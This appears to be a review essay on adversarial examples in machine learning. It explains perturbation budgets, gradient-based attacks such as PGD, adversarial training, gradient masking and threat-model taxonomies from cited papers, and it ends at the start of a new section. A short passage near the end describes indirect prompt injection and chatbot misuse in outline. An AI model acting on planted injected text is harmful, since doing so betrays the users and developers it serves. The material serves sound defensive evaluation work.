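# Taxonomies of adversarial examples and what they imply for defences

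## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are photographs that the model labelled correctly until someone changed their pixels, too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the wider subject back to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the text of the e-mails.

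Attackers have reason to look for adversarial examples wherever a model guards something. Looking for them is also useful where nobody is attacking, because a deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

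### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. The image is a list $x$ of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel (three per pixel for colour). A neural network with parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into one score for each class, and the predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest scores tie. An attacker wants a change to the pixels, called a perturbation, that moves the image across this boundary while people still see the same thing in it.

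Finding that change by trial and error would be impractical, since even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers. The attacker instead uses the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label $y$. Engineers train a network by computing how the loss responds to each parameter and adjusting the parameters to lower it. The same calculus gives the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, whose entry for each pixel is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses this gradient to change the pixel values in a way that raises the loss.

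In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a correctly classified image a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images. Random noise did much less harm. Even when noise made handwritten digits barely readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Researchers have disagreed about the cause from the start. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that there were rare "pockets" of misclassified inputs, while others soon attributed the errors to the nearly linear behaviour of networks.

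### The broad definition and the narrow one

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out both definitions in common use. On the broad one, an adversarial example is any input $x^*$ that someone has constructed so that

$$f(x^*) \neq \mathcal{O}(x^*),$$

where $\mathcal{O}(x^*)$ is the true label, the class that people would assign to the input. There is no limit on size here, and no need for an original image. The trouble is practical. To check a candidate, someone has to look at it and label it, and an attack may generate millions of candidates.

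So most work uses a narrower definition. Start from an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, and fix a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed. A second input $x'$ is then an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon.$$

A computer can check both conditions without human judgement, but the definition works only if every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has the same true label as $x$.

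Suppose that a message is spam exactly when it contains both of two words, and that a filter applies exactly this rule. Deleting one of the words from a spam message makes it legitimate, and the filter correctly changes its prediction. With a budget of one word, the narrow definition nevertheless counts this as an adversarial example against a perfect classifier. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, studied rules of this kind and found that the choice of definition can change the measured robustness a great deal. Their three definitions compare the new prediction $f(x')$ with the old prediction, with the true label of $x$, or with the true label of $x'$. All three agree if the classifier was right about $x$ and every $x'$ within the budget has the same true label as $x$. The second condition seems safe to assume for photographs and tiny budgets,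 but with larger budgets some perturbations change the true label.

### Three ways to measure a change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three distances that most attacks use. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add up the squares, take the root. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. Take a three-pixel image, $x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.60)$, and three altered versions of it:

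| Altered image | Change | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.53, 0.56) | (0, +0.03, −0.04) | 2 | 0.050 | 0.04 |
| (0.23, 0.53, 0.63) | (+0.03, +0.03, +0.03) | 3 | 0.052 | 0.03 |
| (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) | (0, 0, +0.30) | 1 | 0.300 | 0.30 |

The top row is closest to the original under $L_2$, the middle row under $L_\infty$, and the bottom row under $L_0$. A robustness measurement therefore means little unless the reader knows which distance was used.

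*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, set budgets that much of the field uses. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it allows 8/255 under $L_\infty$ or 0.5 under $L_2$; for the larger photographs of ImageNet, it allows 4/255 under $L_\infty$. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets every pixel value move by up to eight levels. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are far from equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $L_2$ budget. As Carlini and Wagner concede, none of these distances tracks human judgements of similarity very well, but researchers keep using them because they are precise.

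### Projected gradient descent

Given a distance and a budget, the standard search for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker knows the whole model, and under $L_\infty$ proceeds as follows:

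1. Pick a random starting point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection. (Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1.)
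5. Return to step 2, and after a fixed number of rounds check whether the classifier gets the result wrong.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

For the earlier three-pixel image, with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, the attack starts at the random point (0.21, 0.49, 0.60). If the gradient there has signs (+, −, +), the first step leads to (0.23, 0.47, 0.62), which is within the budget. If the signs at the new point are (+, +, +), the second step leads to (0.25, 0.49, 0.64). The first and third pixels are now outside the budget, so the projection returns them to 0.23 and 0.63.

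PGD uses only the sign of the gradient and ignores its size. Under $L_\infty$ each pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so if the loss were a linear function of the pixels, the attacker would do best to change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already used this single step as an attack, the fast gradient sign method. Real loss surfaces curve, so PGD takes shorter steps and recomputes the direction each time.

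PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point within the budget. To investigate this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist.

### Adversarial training

The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

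$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimization by choosing network parameters that keep that loss low. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the engineer runs PGD against the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The perturbed images keep their original labels $y$, so this method, too, assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label.

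A classical result, Danskin's theorem, justifies updating on the perturbed images as though they were fixed data if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also found that the attack used in training must be strong. Networks trained against the one-step attack with a large budget learned to resist that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered, as small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every input.

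### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It can be far lower than clean accuracy, the share labelled correctly without any perturbation. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that an undefended CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy with a budget of 8/255.

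The difficulty is in the word "every". To show that an image is safe, one would have to rule out all the perturbations in the budget, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators run an attack instead and count the images that survive. Suppose that of 100 test images a classifier gets 10 wrong from the outset, 45 have an adversarial example within the budget, and 45 have none. If the attack finds 30 of the 45 adversarial examples, the evaluator reports 60% robust accuracy, and the truth is 45%. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. A certified defence, which comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, bounds the figure from the other side:

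$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Accuracy against a particular attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network shows. At a budget of 8/255, the same network scored 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with seven steps and 45.8% against PGD with twenty. They also point to a much worse overestimate in earlier work, which reported 70% accuracy at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image one label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right at most 10% of the time.

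Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four different attacks into a package called AutoAttack to make overestimates of robustness rarer. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they counted an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeded. They measured lower robust accuracy than had been published for every defence they tested except one, where their result was within 0.03 percentage points of the published figure. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test.

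A fixed package of attacks such as AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a classifier that adds random noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and merges predictions from several layers by a special rule. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8%. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced this to 54.0%. The team then built adversarial examples against a copy of the model that merged its predictions by simple averaging, and these reduced the original model's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps with a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. These figures come from 100 test images and have an uncertainty of two or three points, which is small compared with the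 total fall of about fifty points. The defence had masked its gradients, so they no longer pointed towards the nearby adversarial examples that still existed. Exposing this took an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

The bound also depends on the attack staying within the perturbation budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found a bug in an earlier version of the same evaluation that let perturbations grow to ten times the budget.

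Even a correct robustness figure is an average over test images. To find the weakest cases, Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted mislabelled images in the training set and then searched for perturbations that restored the correct label. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with 1% of the images mislabelled, they succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images whose false label the model had learned. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. The gap shows how far the weakest points can be from the average, but the comparison is uneven because they chose images close to the decision boundary, and a false label among correctly labelled neighbours ought to be easy to undo.

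### What researchers sort by

Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, so researchers have also tried to classify them. Security research starts from the threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, knows and wants. For linear classifiers, one scheme sorts adversarial examples by how the decision boundary tilts relative to the data. Other researchers ask whether an adversarial example lies on or off the data manifold, the low-dimensional set that natural images are thought to occupy. A fourth approach sorts by cause, separating examples that exploit real patterns in the data from those that exploit a quirk of one trained model. Another possible cause is interference between features, when a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. Theorists have distinguished learning problems where no robust classifier exists from those where one exists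 but can't feasibly be found. Adversarial examples can also be sorted by whether the model reacts too much or too little to a change in the input.

The choice matters because a defence usually works by removing a supposed cause of adversarial examples. If they have some other cause, they survive the defence, and a weak evaluation may not show this. For instance, training a model to ignore every change within $\varepsilon$ does not help when such a change alters the true label, because the model should then change its prediction.

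As Carlini and Wagner reconstruct its rationale, defensive distillation was meant to prevent adversarial examples by reducing overfitting, which gives a highly nonlinear network blind spots where those examples lie. The method trains one network, records the probabilities it assigns to each class, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities instead of the hard labels. It cut the success rate of the attacks that existed then from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three stronger attacks, one for each distance, and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that this explanation of adversarial examples was wrong. If networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, there were no blind spots for distillation to remove.

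## Sorting by what the attacker may change, know and achieve

Security researchers were sorting attacks on learning systems by what the attacker could do before anyone had fooled a deep network with an altered photograph. They worked on spam filters, virus scanners and intrusion detectors, whose attackers had money at stake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) presents the mature form of a scheme that some of the same researchers first proposed in 2006. The scheme classifies attacks by their influence, the security violation they cause, and their specificity.

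Influence separates causative attacks, which tamper with the training data, from exploratory attacks, which work only through the inputs sent to the trained model. The violation is one of integrity if harmful inputs pass as harmless, of availability if errors become so frequent that the system is useless, and of privacy if the system's answers reveal confidential information. Specificity ranges from attacks aimed at a single input to attacks for which any error in a broad class is enough.

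A spammer who disguises the tell-tale words in a message is making an exploratory attack on integrity. Huang and colleagues demonstrated a causative attack on the availability of SpamBayes, a spam filter. The attacker sends messages that contain a large share of the words in the victim's language. When the filter retrains on them, it raises the spam score of every word they contain and starts blocking ordinary mail. A victim who loses enough mail will probably switch the filter off and see all the spam. In a more specific version, the attacker tries to block one legitimate message, such as a customer's order to a competitor, by using only words likely to occur in it.

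Adversarial examples are all exploratory, because the attacker changes the input and not the model. Vetting the training data would therefore help against the SpamBayes attack but not against adversarial examples. Most of them are also integrity violations, so the 2011 scheme puts nearly the whole subject in one category, which later schemes had to subdivide. The meaning of "targeted" also changed. Huang and colleagues use it for an attack aimed at a particular input, whereas later work uses it for an attack aimed at a particular wrong label.

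### Goals and knowledge

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, arranged attackers in a grid. One side lists four goals in order of difficulty. The easiest is to lower the classifier's confidence, and the next is to get any wrong label. The third is to produce some input that gets a chosen label, such as a pattern of speckles that the network classifies as a 3. The hardest is to get a chosen label for a particular image, such as making the network classify an existing picture of a 7 as a 3.

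The other side of the grid lists five levels of knowledge. The best-informed attacker has the training data and the complete network, including its parameters. The next has only the network. The third has data of the same kind as the training set and can use it to train a substitute. The fourth has "oracle" access, which means they can submit inputs and observe the outputs. The least-informed attacker has a fixed collection of past inputs and outputs. Papernot and colleagues call this order loose. It can't be strict, because an attacker with only data and one with only oracle access can each do things the other cannot.

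Their own attack was designed for the hardest goal and required knowledge only of the network. It computes how strongly each pixel affects each class score, then changes the few pixels that most raise the chosen class's score relative to the others. On handwritten digits, it succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 out of 784.

Such a grid is useful in practice because it shows which security claims carry over from one attacker to another. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows the parameters also withstands one who doesn't, since the first attacker can always ignore them, but the reverse doesn't follow.

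Two years later Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, surveyed the methods of attack that had accumulated by then. They sorted these by threat model, by perturbation and by the benchmark used for testing, and split the threat model into four parts. Two of the parts are familiar: whether the attacker knows the network (white-box) or only its outputs (black-box), and whether the attack aims at a chosen label. A third separates false positives from false negatives. Malware that passes as harmless is a false negative, and so are most adversarial photographs, in which people still recognise an object that the network misses. An example of a false positive is an image that nobody can recognise but that a network confidently assigns to a class. (Yuan and colleagues use the statistical names, Type I and Type II errors. Other work on adversarial examples uses the same labels for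 different things.)

The fourth part of their threat model, attack frequency, separates attacks that compute a perturbation once from those that refine it over many rounds. Unlike the other parts, it describes the algorithm, and an attacker can use the slower, iterative kind unless time is short. Including it in the threat model makes it easy to conclude that an attacker is weak when only the search was weak.

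The most widely used scheme today comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are again to break availability, integrity or privacy. Adversarial examples are "evasion attacks", which happen after training, violate integrity, and require control over the test inputs or just the ability to query the model. Grey-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box, and might know a network's design but not its parameters. A white-box attacker with full knowledge also knows about any defence in place, so the standard worst case includes adaptive attacks.

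Keeping the model secret protects it less than one might expect. If a system returns confidence scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient without seeing any parameters, by raising and lowering one pixel value $i$ by a small amount $h$ and comparing the losses:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ is the change that affects pixel value $i$ alone. Doing this for every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image would take 6,144 queries for a single gradient. Better methods exist, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries in total, some of them using only the predicted labels. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and rely on transfer. Limiting the number of queries is a reasonable defence against the first approach and no defence against a substitute trained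 on other data.

Vassilev and colleagues also collected cases from outside the laboratory. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of someone else. A study of a commercial phishing-page detector found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none seemed to have used an optimization method such as PGD.

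### What the attacker may change

None of these attackers kept to a perturbation budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) had already argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers have no reason to. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a random image from the data and must keep any changes within a budget $\varepsilon$. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

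The usual motivating example is an attacker who makes a driverless car miss a stop sign by computing a subtle pattern and applying it with stickers. The attacker could also put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing one anyway. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less noticeable change can help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or use it for longer. But this is only a preference, and an attacker who fails with an invisible change will try a visible one.

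"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposed replacing the standard rules with five sets of rules, which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting input and in which conditions the final input must meet.

| Rule | Starting point | What the result must satisfy | A concrete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People cannot tell it from the original | Running PGD on a photograph with a very small budget (no real case known to Gilmer and colleagues) |
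| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | The content is still there | Cropping a pay-per-view boxing match so that a copyright detector misses it |
| Non-suspicious input | Free | It looks like a real input | Getting past face-recognition cameras in a disguise that the guards don't notice |
| Content-constrained input | Free | It carries a required message or function | Composing an advertisement as an image to avoid a spam filter, or rewriting malware that must still run |
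| Unconstrained input | Free | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone with anything that its face recognition accepts |

These are rules for attackers, not kinds of image, so the same image can be allowed under several of them. Any indistinguishable change also preserves the content, and the last rule allows anything. A classifier that fails against tiny perturbations therefore fails under the looser rules too. This is the best argument for the standard rules, because failing the test is informative even if no real attacker would follow them. Passing the test shows much less. The non-suspicious and content-constrained rules only overlap. A spam message full of odd spellings satisfies the second but not the first, because it delivers its advertisement but looks suspicious to anyone who reads it.

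The column for the starting point matters more than it may seem, because it changes what a defender should measure. Write $A(x)$ for the inputs an attacker may produce from a given $x$. If the attacker has to accept whatever $x$ comes up, the relevant number is an average over the data,

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } x' \in A(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq \mathcal{O}(x')\big],$$

which is one minus robust accuracy if every change in $A(x)$ preserves the true label. If the attacker may start anywhere, the question is only whether a suitable $x'$ exists and how long it takes to find. Suppose a classifier has 60% robust accuracy, an excellent score on some benchmarks. An attacker who can try ten independent starting images, and find the adversarial examples where they exist, fails on all ten with probability $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

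### Examples that need no budget, or no change

Several named kinds of adversarial example fit into this scheme. Researchers call an example unrestricted if it doesn't have to stay close to an original image. In 2018 Yang Song and colleagues made such examples by searching the outputs of a generative network for pictures that people would put in one class and the classifier in another. These are content-constrained inputs, since each has to show a recognisable member of its class. The unrecognisable "fooling images" that Papernot and colleagues mention, such as a noise pattern that a network labels as a television, are allowed only under the unconstrained rule. People would not put them in any of the classes, so they have no true label in the ordinary sense.

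A universal perturbation is a single small change that causes errors when added to most images. It is small enough to fall under the standard rules, but the attacker accepts a further restriction by computing one $\delta$ in advance and using it on every $x$. The attack therefore takes less computation to repeat and needs no access to the image beforehand. Vassilev and colleagues note that universal perturbations made for one network also work on networks of other designs. Their weakness follows from Gilmer and colleagues' point about who moves first. Any attack that does not depend on the defender's current model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so a defender who obtains samples can train on them. An attacker who moves second can compute a new $\delta$ against the retrained model.

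Natural adversarial examples are unmodified photographs that a classifier gets wrong. An attacker can use them under any of the five rules by making no change, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack. A classifier with a 5% error rate has about a 95% chance of getting at least one of sixty random images wrong. People did much the same for fun with a phone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog, and fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. Natural errors can evidently transfer between networks too. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues later collected 7,500 photographs that one ImageNet network misclassified, and a network of another design labelled only about 2% of them correctly.

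Many defences lower clean accuracy, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that these defences make a classifier more vulnerable to the test-set attack. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed about how much this matters and wrote a dissent in the paper. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks one point per image, a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, but most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify that point.

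Goodfellow proposed settling the trade-off by estimating what share of inputs come from attackers. If a defence lowers clean accuracy by 10 points and raises accuracy under attack by 40, it improves overall accuracy once attackers supply more than $10/(10+40) = 20\%$ of the inputs. In one published comparison the break-even share was 7.1%. That figure is based on an attack with only ten steps, and a more thorough search could shrink the defended model's gain and raise the threshold. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, but in a spam filter, losing an important message is worse than letting an advertisement through.

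The defence should suit the rules that apply to the attacker. Spam filtering is a repeated game, so the operator can retrain the filter on the tricks that spammers used last week. A filter for deliberate misspellings made sense when spammers relied on them, even though it could not be perfect. Malware detectors do better with features that are hard for an attacker to alter. A social network can ban an account after its first prohibited upload, which leaves the attacker very few queries. Adversarial training against small perturbations is a sensible defence under the standard rules, but it would probably not help the owner of the stolen phone.

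### Four things that "strong attack" can mean

Researchers use the word "strong" for at least four properties of an attack. An attack may be strong because it needs only a small perturbation, because the network gives the wrong label with high confidence, because its examples transfer to many other models, or because its search is thorough and finds an adversarial example wherever there is one. (For linear classifiers, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin measure strength as an angle.)

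Making the smallest change and causing the most confident error can be conflicting goals. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong label. In the same year Battista Biggio and colleagues, working independently, looked for the examples that the classifier would get wrong with the greatest confidence. A two-pixel classifier illustrates the difference. Let its score be $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$ with $w = (3, 4)$, and let it give the correct class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The weight vector has length 5, so moving the input a distance $d$ straight towards the boundary lowers the score by $5d$. If the score starts at 1, the boundary is 0.2 away. An attacker who stops there makes the smallest possible change, but the classifier gives each class a probability of 50%. To reach 95% confidence in the wrong class, the attacker must lower the score to about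 −2.94, which means moving the input 0.79, almost four times as far.

An example that only just crosses one network's boundary may well fail on another network whose boundary lies slightly elsewhere. According to work cited by Vassilev and colleagues, transfer also depends on the target's vulnerability and on the complexity of the substitute model the attacker used to prepare the example.

Testing a defence within a fixed perturbation budget requires a thorough search for adversarial examples. High confidence in the wrong answer is irrelevant, because a narrow error is still an error. Transfer to other models is also irrelevant if the attacker can work on the target model directly, and a perturbation can be any size within the budget. An evaluator may report that a defence survived "strong attacks", meaning attacks that transfer well or that did great damage to undefended networks, but this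 does not show that no adversarial examples remain.

### How a weak search makes a defence look sound

The easiest way for a defence to survive a gradient-based attack is to have no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest eighth before the network receives it. Pixels at 0.55 and 0.551 both become 0.5, so small changes don't affect the loss, the gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point. But an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can raise the pixel from 0.55 to 0.58, which rounds to 0.625. The network receives a change of 0.125, about four times the budget. Rounding removes the gradient that would lead PGD to the adversarial example, but it may even make the perturbation more powerful.

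*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some included a step like rounding that has no useful derivative, some added randomness so that each gradient pointed somewhere different, and some ran such long computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues practised it was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

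The remedies are not part of plain PGD, but they are fairly simple once the evaluator knows what the defence does. For the rounding step, the attacker runs the real defence forwards but computes the gradient as though rounding left the pixel unchanged, which is roughly true. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation. For a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as Zhang and colleagues did.

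Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for a defence that appears more robust against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. This is a warning sign because the more powerful attacker can imitate the weaker one, and so should do at least as well. If a defence scores better against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks, the white-box search has missed adversarial examples that exist. The same kind of failure has occurred if a defence scores better when any wrong label will do than when the attacker needs a specific one. Checking for inversion takes no extra work, but finding none is only weak evidence that the evaluation is sound, since all the attacks may be weak.

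Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that the obfuscated-gradients study and two others had shown to be weaker than reported by mid-2018. A later team got past another 13 by designing a separate attack for each, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An earlier study had already got past ten methods that tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026 have generally also found that defences that looked robust under fixed attacks do much worse under attacks designed for them.

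Vassilev and colleagues list three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common prediction. For some inputs, it comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain $L_2$ size can change the result. All three approaches reduce accuracy on clean inputs or require more computing time. They also require someone to choose which perturbations to defend against, and no improvement in the search will remove that limitation.

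### From one distance to another

A guarantee under one distance usually implies only a weak guarantee under the others. Take a CIFAR-10 classifier with a proof that no change of $L_2$ size 0.5 alters its prediction. If an attacker moves all 3,072 pixel values by $\varepsilon$, the $L_2$ distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,\varepsilon$, so the proof covers $L_\infty$ budgets up to $0.5/55.4 \approx 0.009$. This is about 2.3/255, less than a third of the usual 8/255. The conversion is worse in the opposite direction. A proof for $L_\infty$ changes of 8/255 covers $L_2$ changes only up to about 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual $L_2$ budget, because an $L_2$ attacker may put the whole change into one pixel value.

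A classifier might be robust beyond what its guarantee covers, but Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh showed in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) that in some problems it cannot be. Their argument compares $L_\infty$ with $L_1$, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. In a simplified version, each input belongs to class +1 or −1, and its first entry equals the class. Its other 10,000 entries are mostly noise, but each leans towards the class by 0.04 on average.

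An $L_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.08 can leave the first entry as it is and shift every weak entry by 0.08, which reverses all their leanings. An $L_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can instead flip the first entry from −1 to +1 and leave the weak ones alone. An input of class +1 after the $L_\infty$ attack has exactly the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the $L_1$ attack. In both, the first entry is +1 and the weak entries lean towards −1. No classifier can tell the two cases apart, so if they are equally common it will be wrong half the time. Yet each attack on its own is easy to resist. Against $L_\infty$ the classifier can rely on the first entry, and against $L_1$ it can add up the weak entries, whose total leaning of 400 the attacker can reduce by only 2.

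Real images need not behave like this, so Tramèr and Boneh also ran experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. No network they trained against several kinds of perturbation was as robust as networks trained against each kind alone. On the digits, training against $L_\infty$, $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because the training led to masked gradients.

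Gilmer and colleagues give a more drastic example with the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. They marked as foreground every pixel within two steps of a bright one and let the attacker change everything else freely. The digits stayed perfectly legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked well. It took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no knowledge of the model. Their point is that the defence was never meant for such changes, and a person trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter has no reason to keep to the distance measure its designers had in mind.

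In *MultiRobustBench* (2023), Sihui Dai and colleagues made the comparison more systematic by testing 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and colour changes, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness across the attacks had improved over time, but all 16 models did worse than random guessing against their worst attack. How serious this is depends on whether the strongest settings are fair, but because attackers choose the attack, the worst case is more useful to a security engineer than the average.

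### Language models

All the distances above approximate a human judgement that the altered input still means what the original did. No distance approximates that judgement well for text. Inserting a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a translation can change every word and preserve it. Vassilev and colleagues add that text is discrete, so an attacker cannot shift a word slightly along a gradient as they can a pixel.

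In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, an attacker who types directly into a chatbot is usually unconstrained, because there is no original text to stay close to and often no third person who might become suspicious. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants text in a document or web page that a model will read on somebody else's behalf. This attacker controls only part of the input, and may have to keep that part non-suspicious if people also read the page.

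What counts as an error also differs between image classifiers and chatbots. Most people would agree on the true label of a photograph. For chatbots, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, a goal that their scheme for predictive systems lacks. Misuse means that the user gets the model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Whether an answer counts as misuse depends on the developer's policy, and a person or another model has to judge it case by case.

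Without an $\varepsilon$, there is no bounded set of inputs to search or certify, so robust accuracy has no direct equivalent. Evaluators can still limit the attacker's queries, computing time or hours of expert work, and a reported success rate means little without those figures. Averages over a fixed list of test prompts are also less reassuring than they look, because the attacker chooses the starting point and may need only one prompt that works.

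The consequences of a successful attack depend increasingly on what the model can do. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to its 2025 scheme that concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, meaning models that act through software tools as well as answer questions. A defender can restrict which files and accounts such a system may reach, which limits the damage from any input, including those nobody thought to test.

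## Sorting by the tilt of the decision boundary

Threat models describe the attacker but don't explain why such small changes work. The first two explanations contradicted each other, since one attributed adversarial examples to the complexity of neural networks and the other to their simplicity. A third, which came out of a critique of both, attributes them to the angle at which the decision boundary passes the data and sorts them by that angle.

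### Pockets and weighted sums

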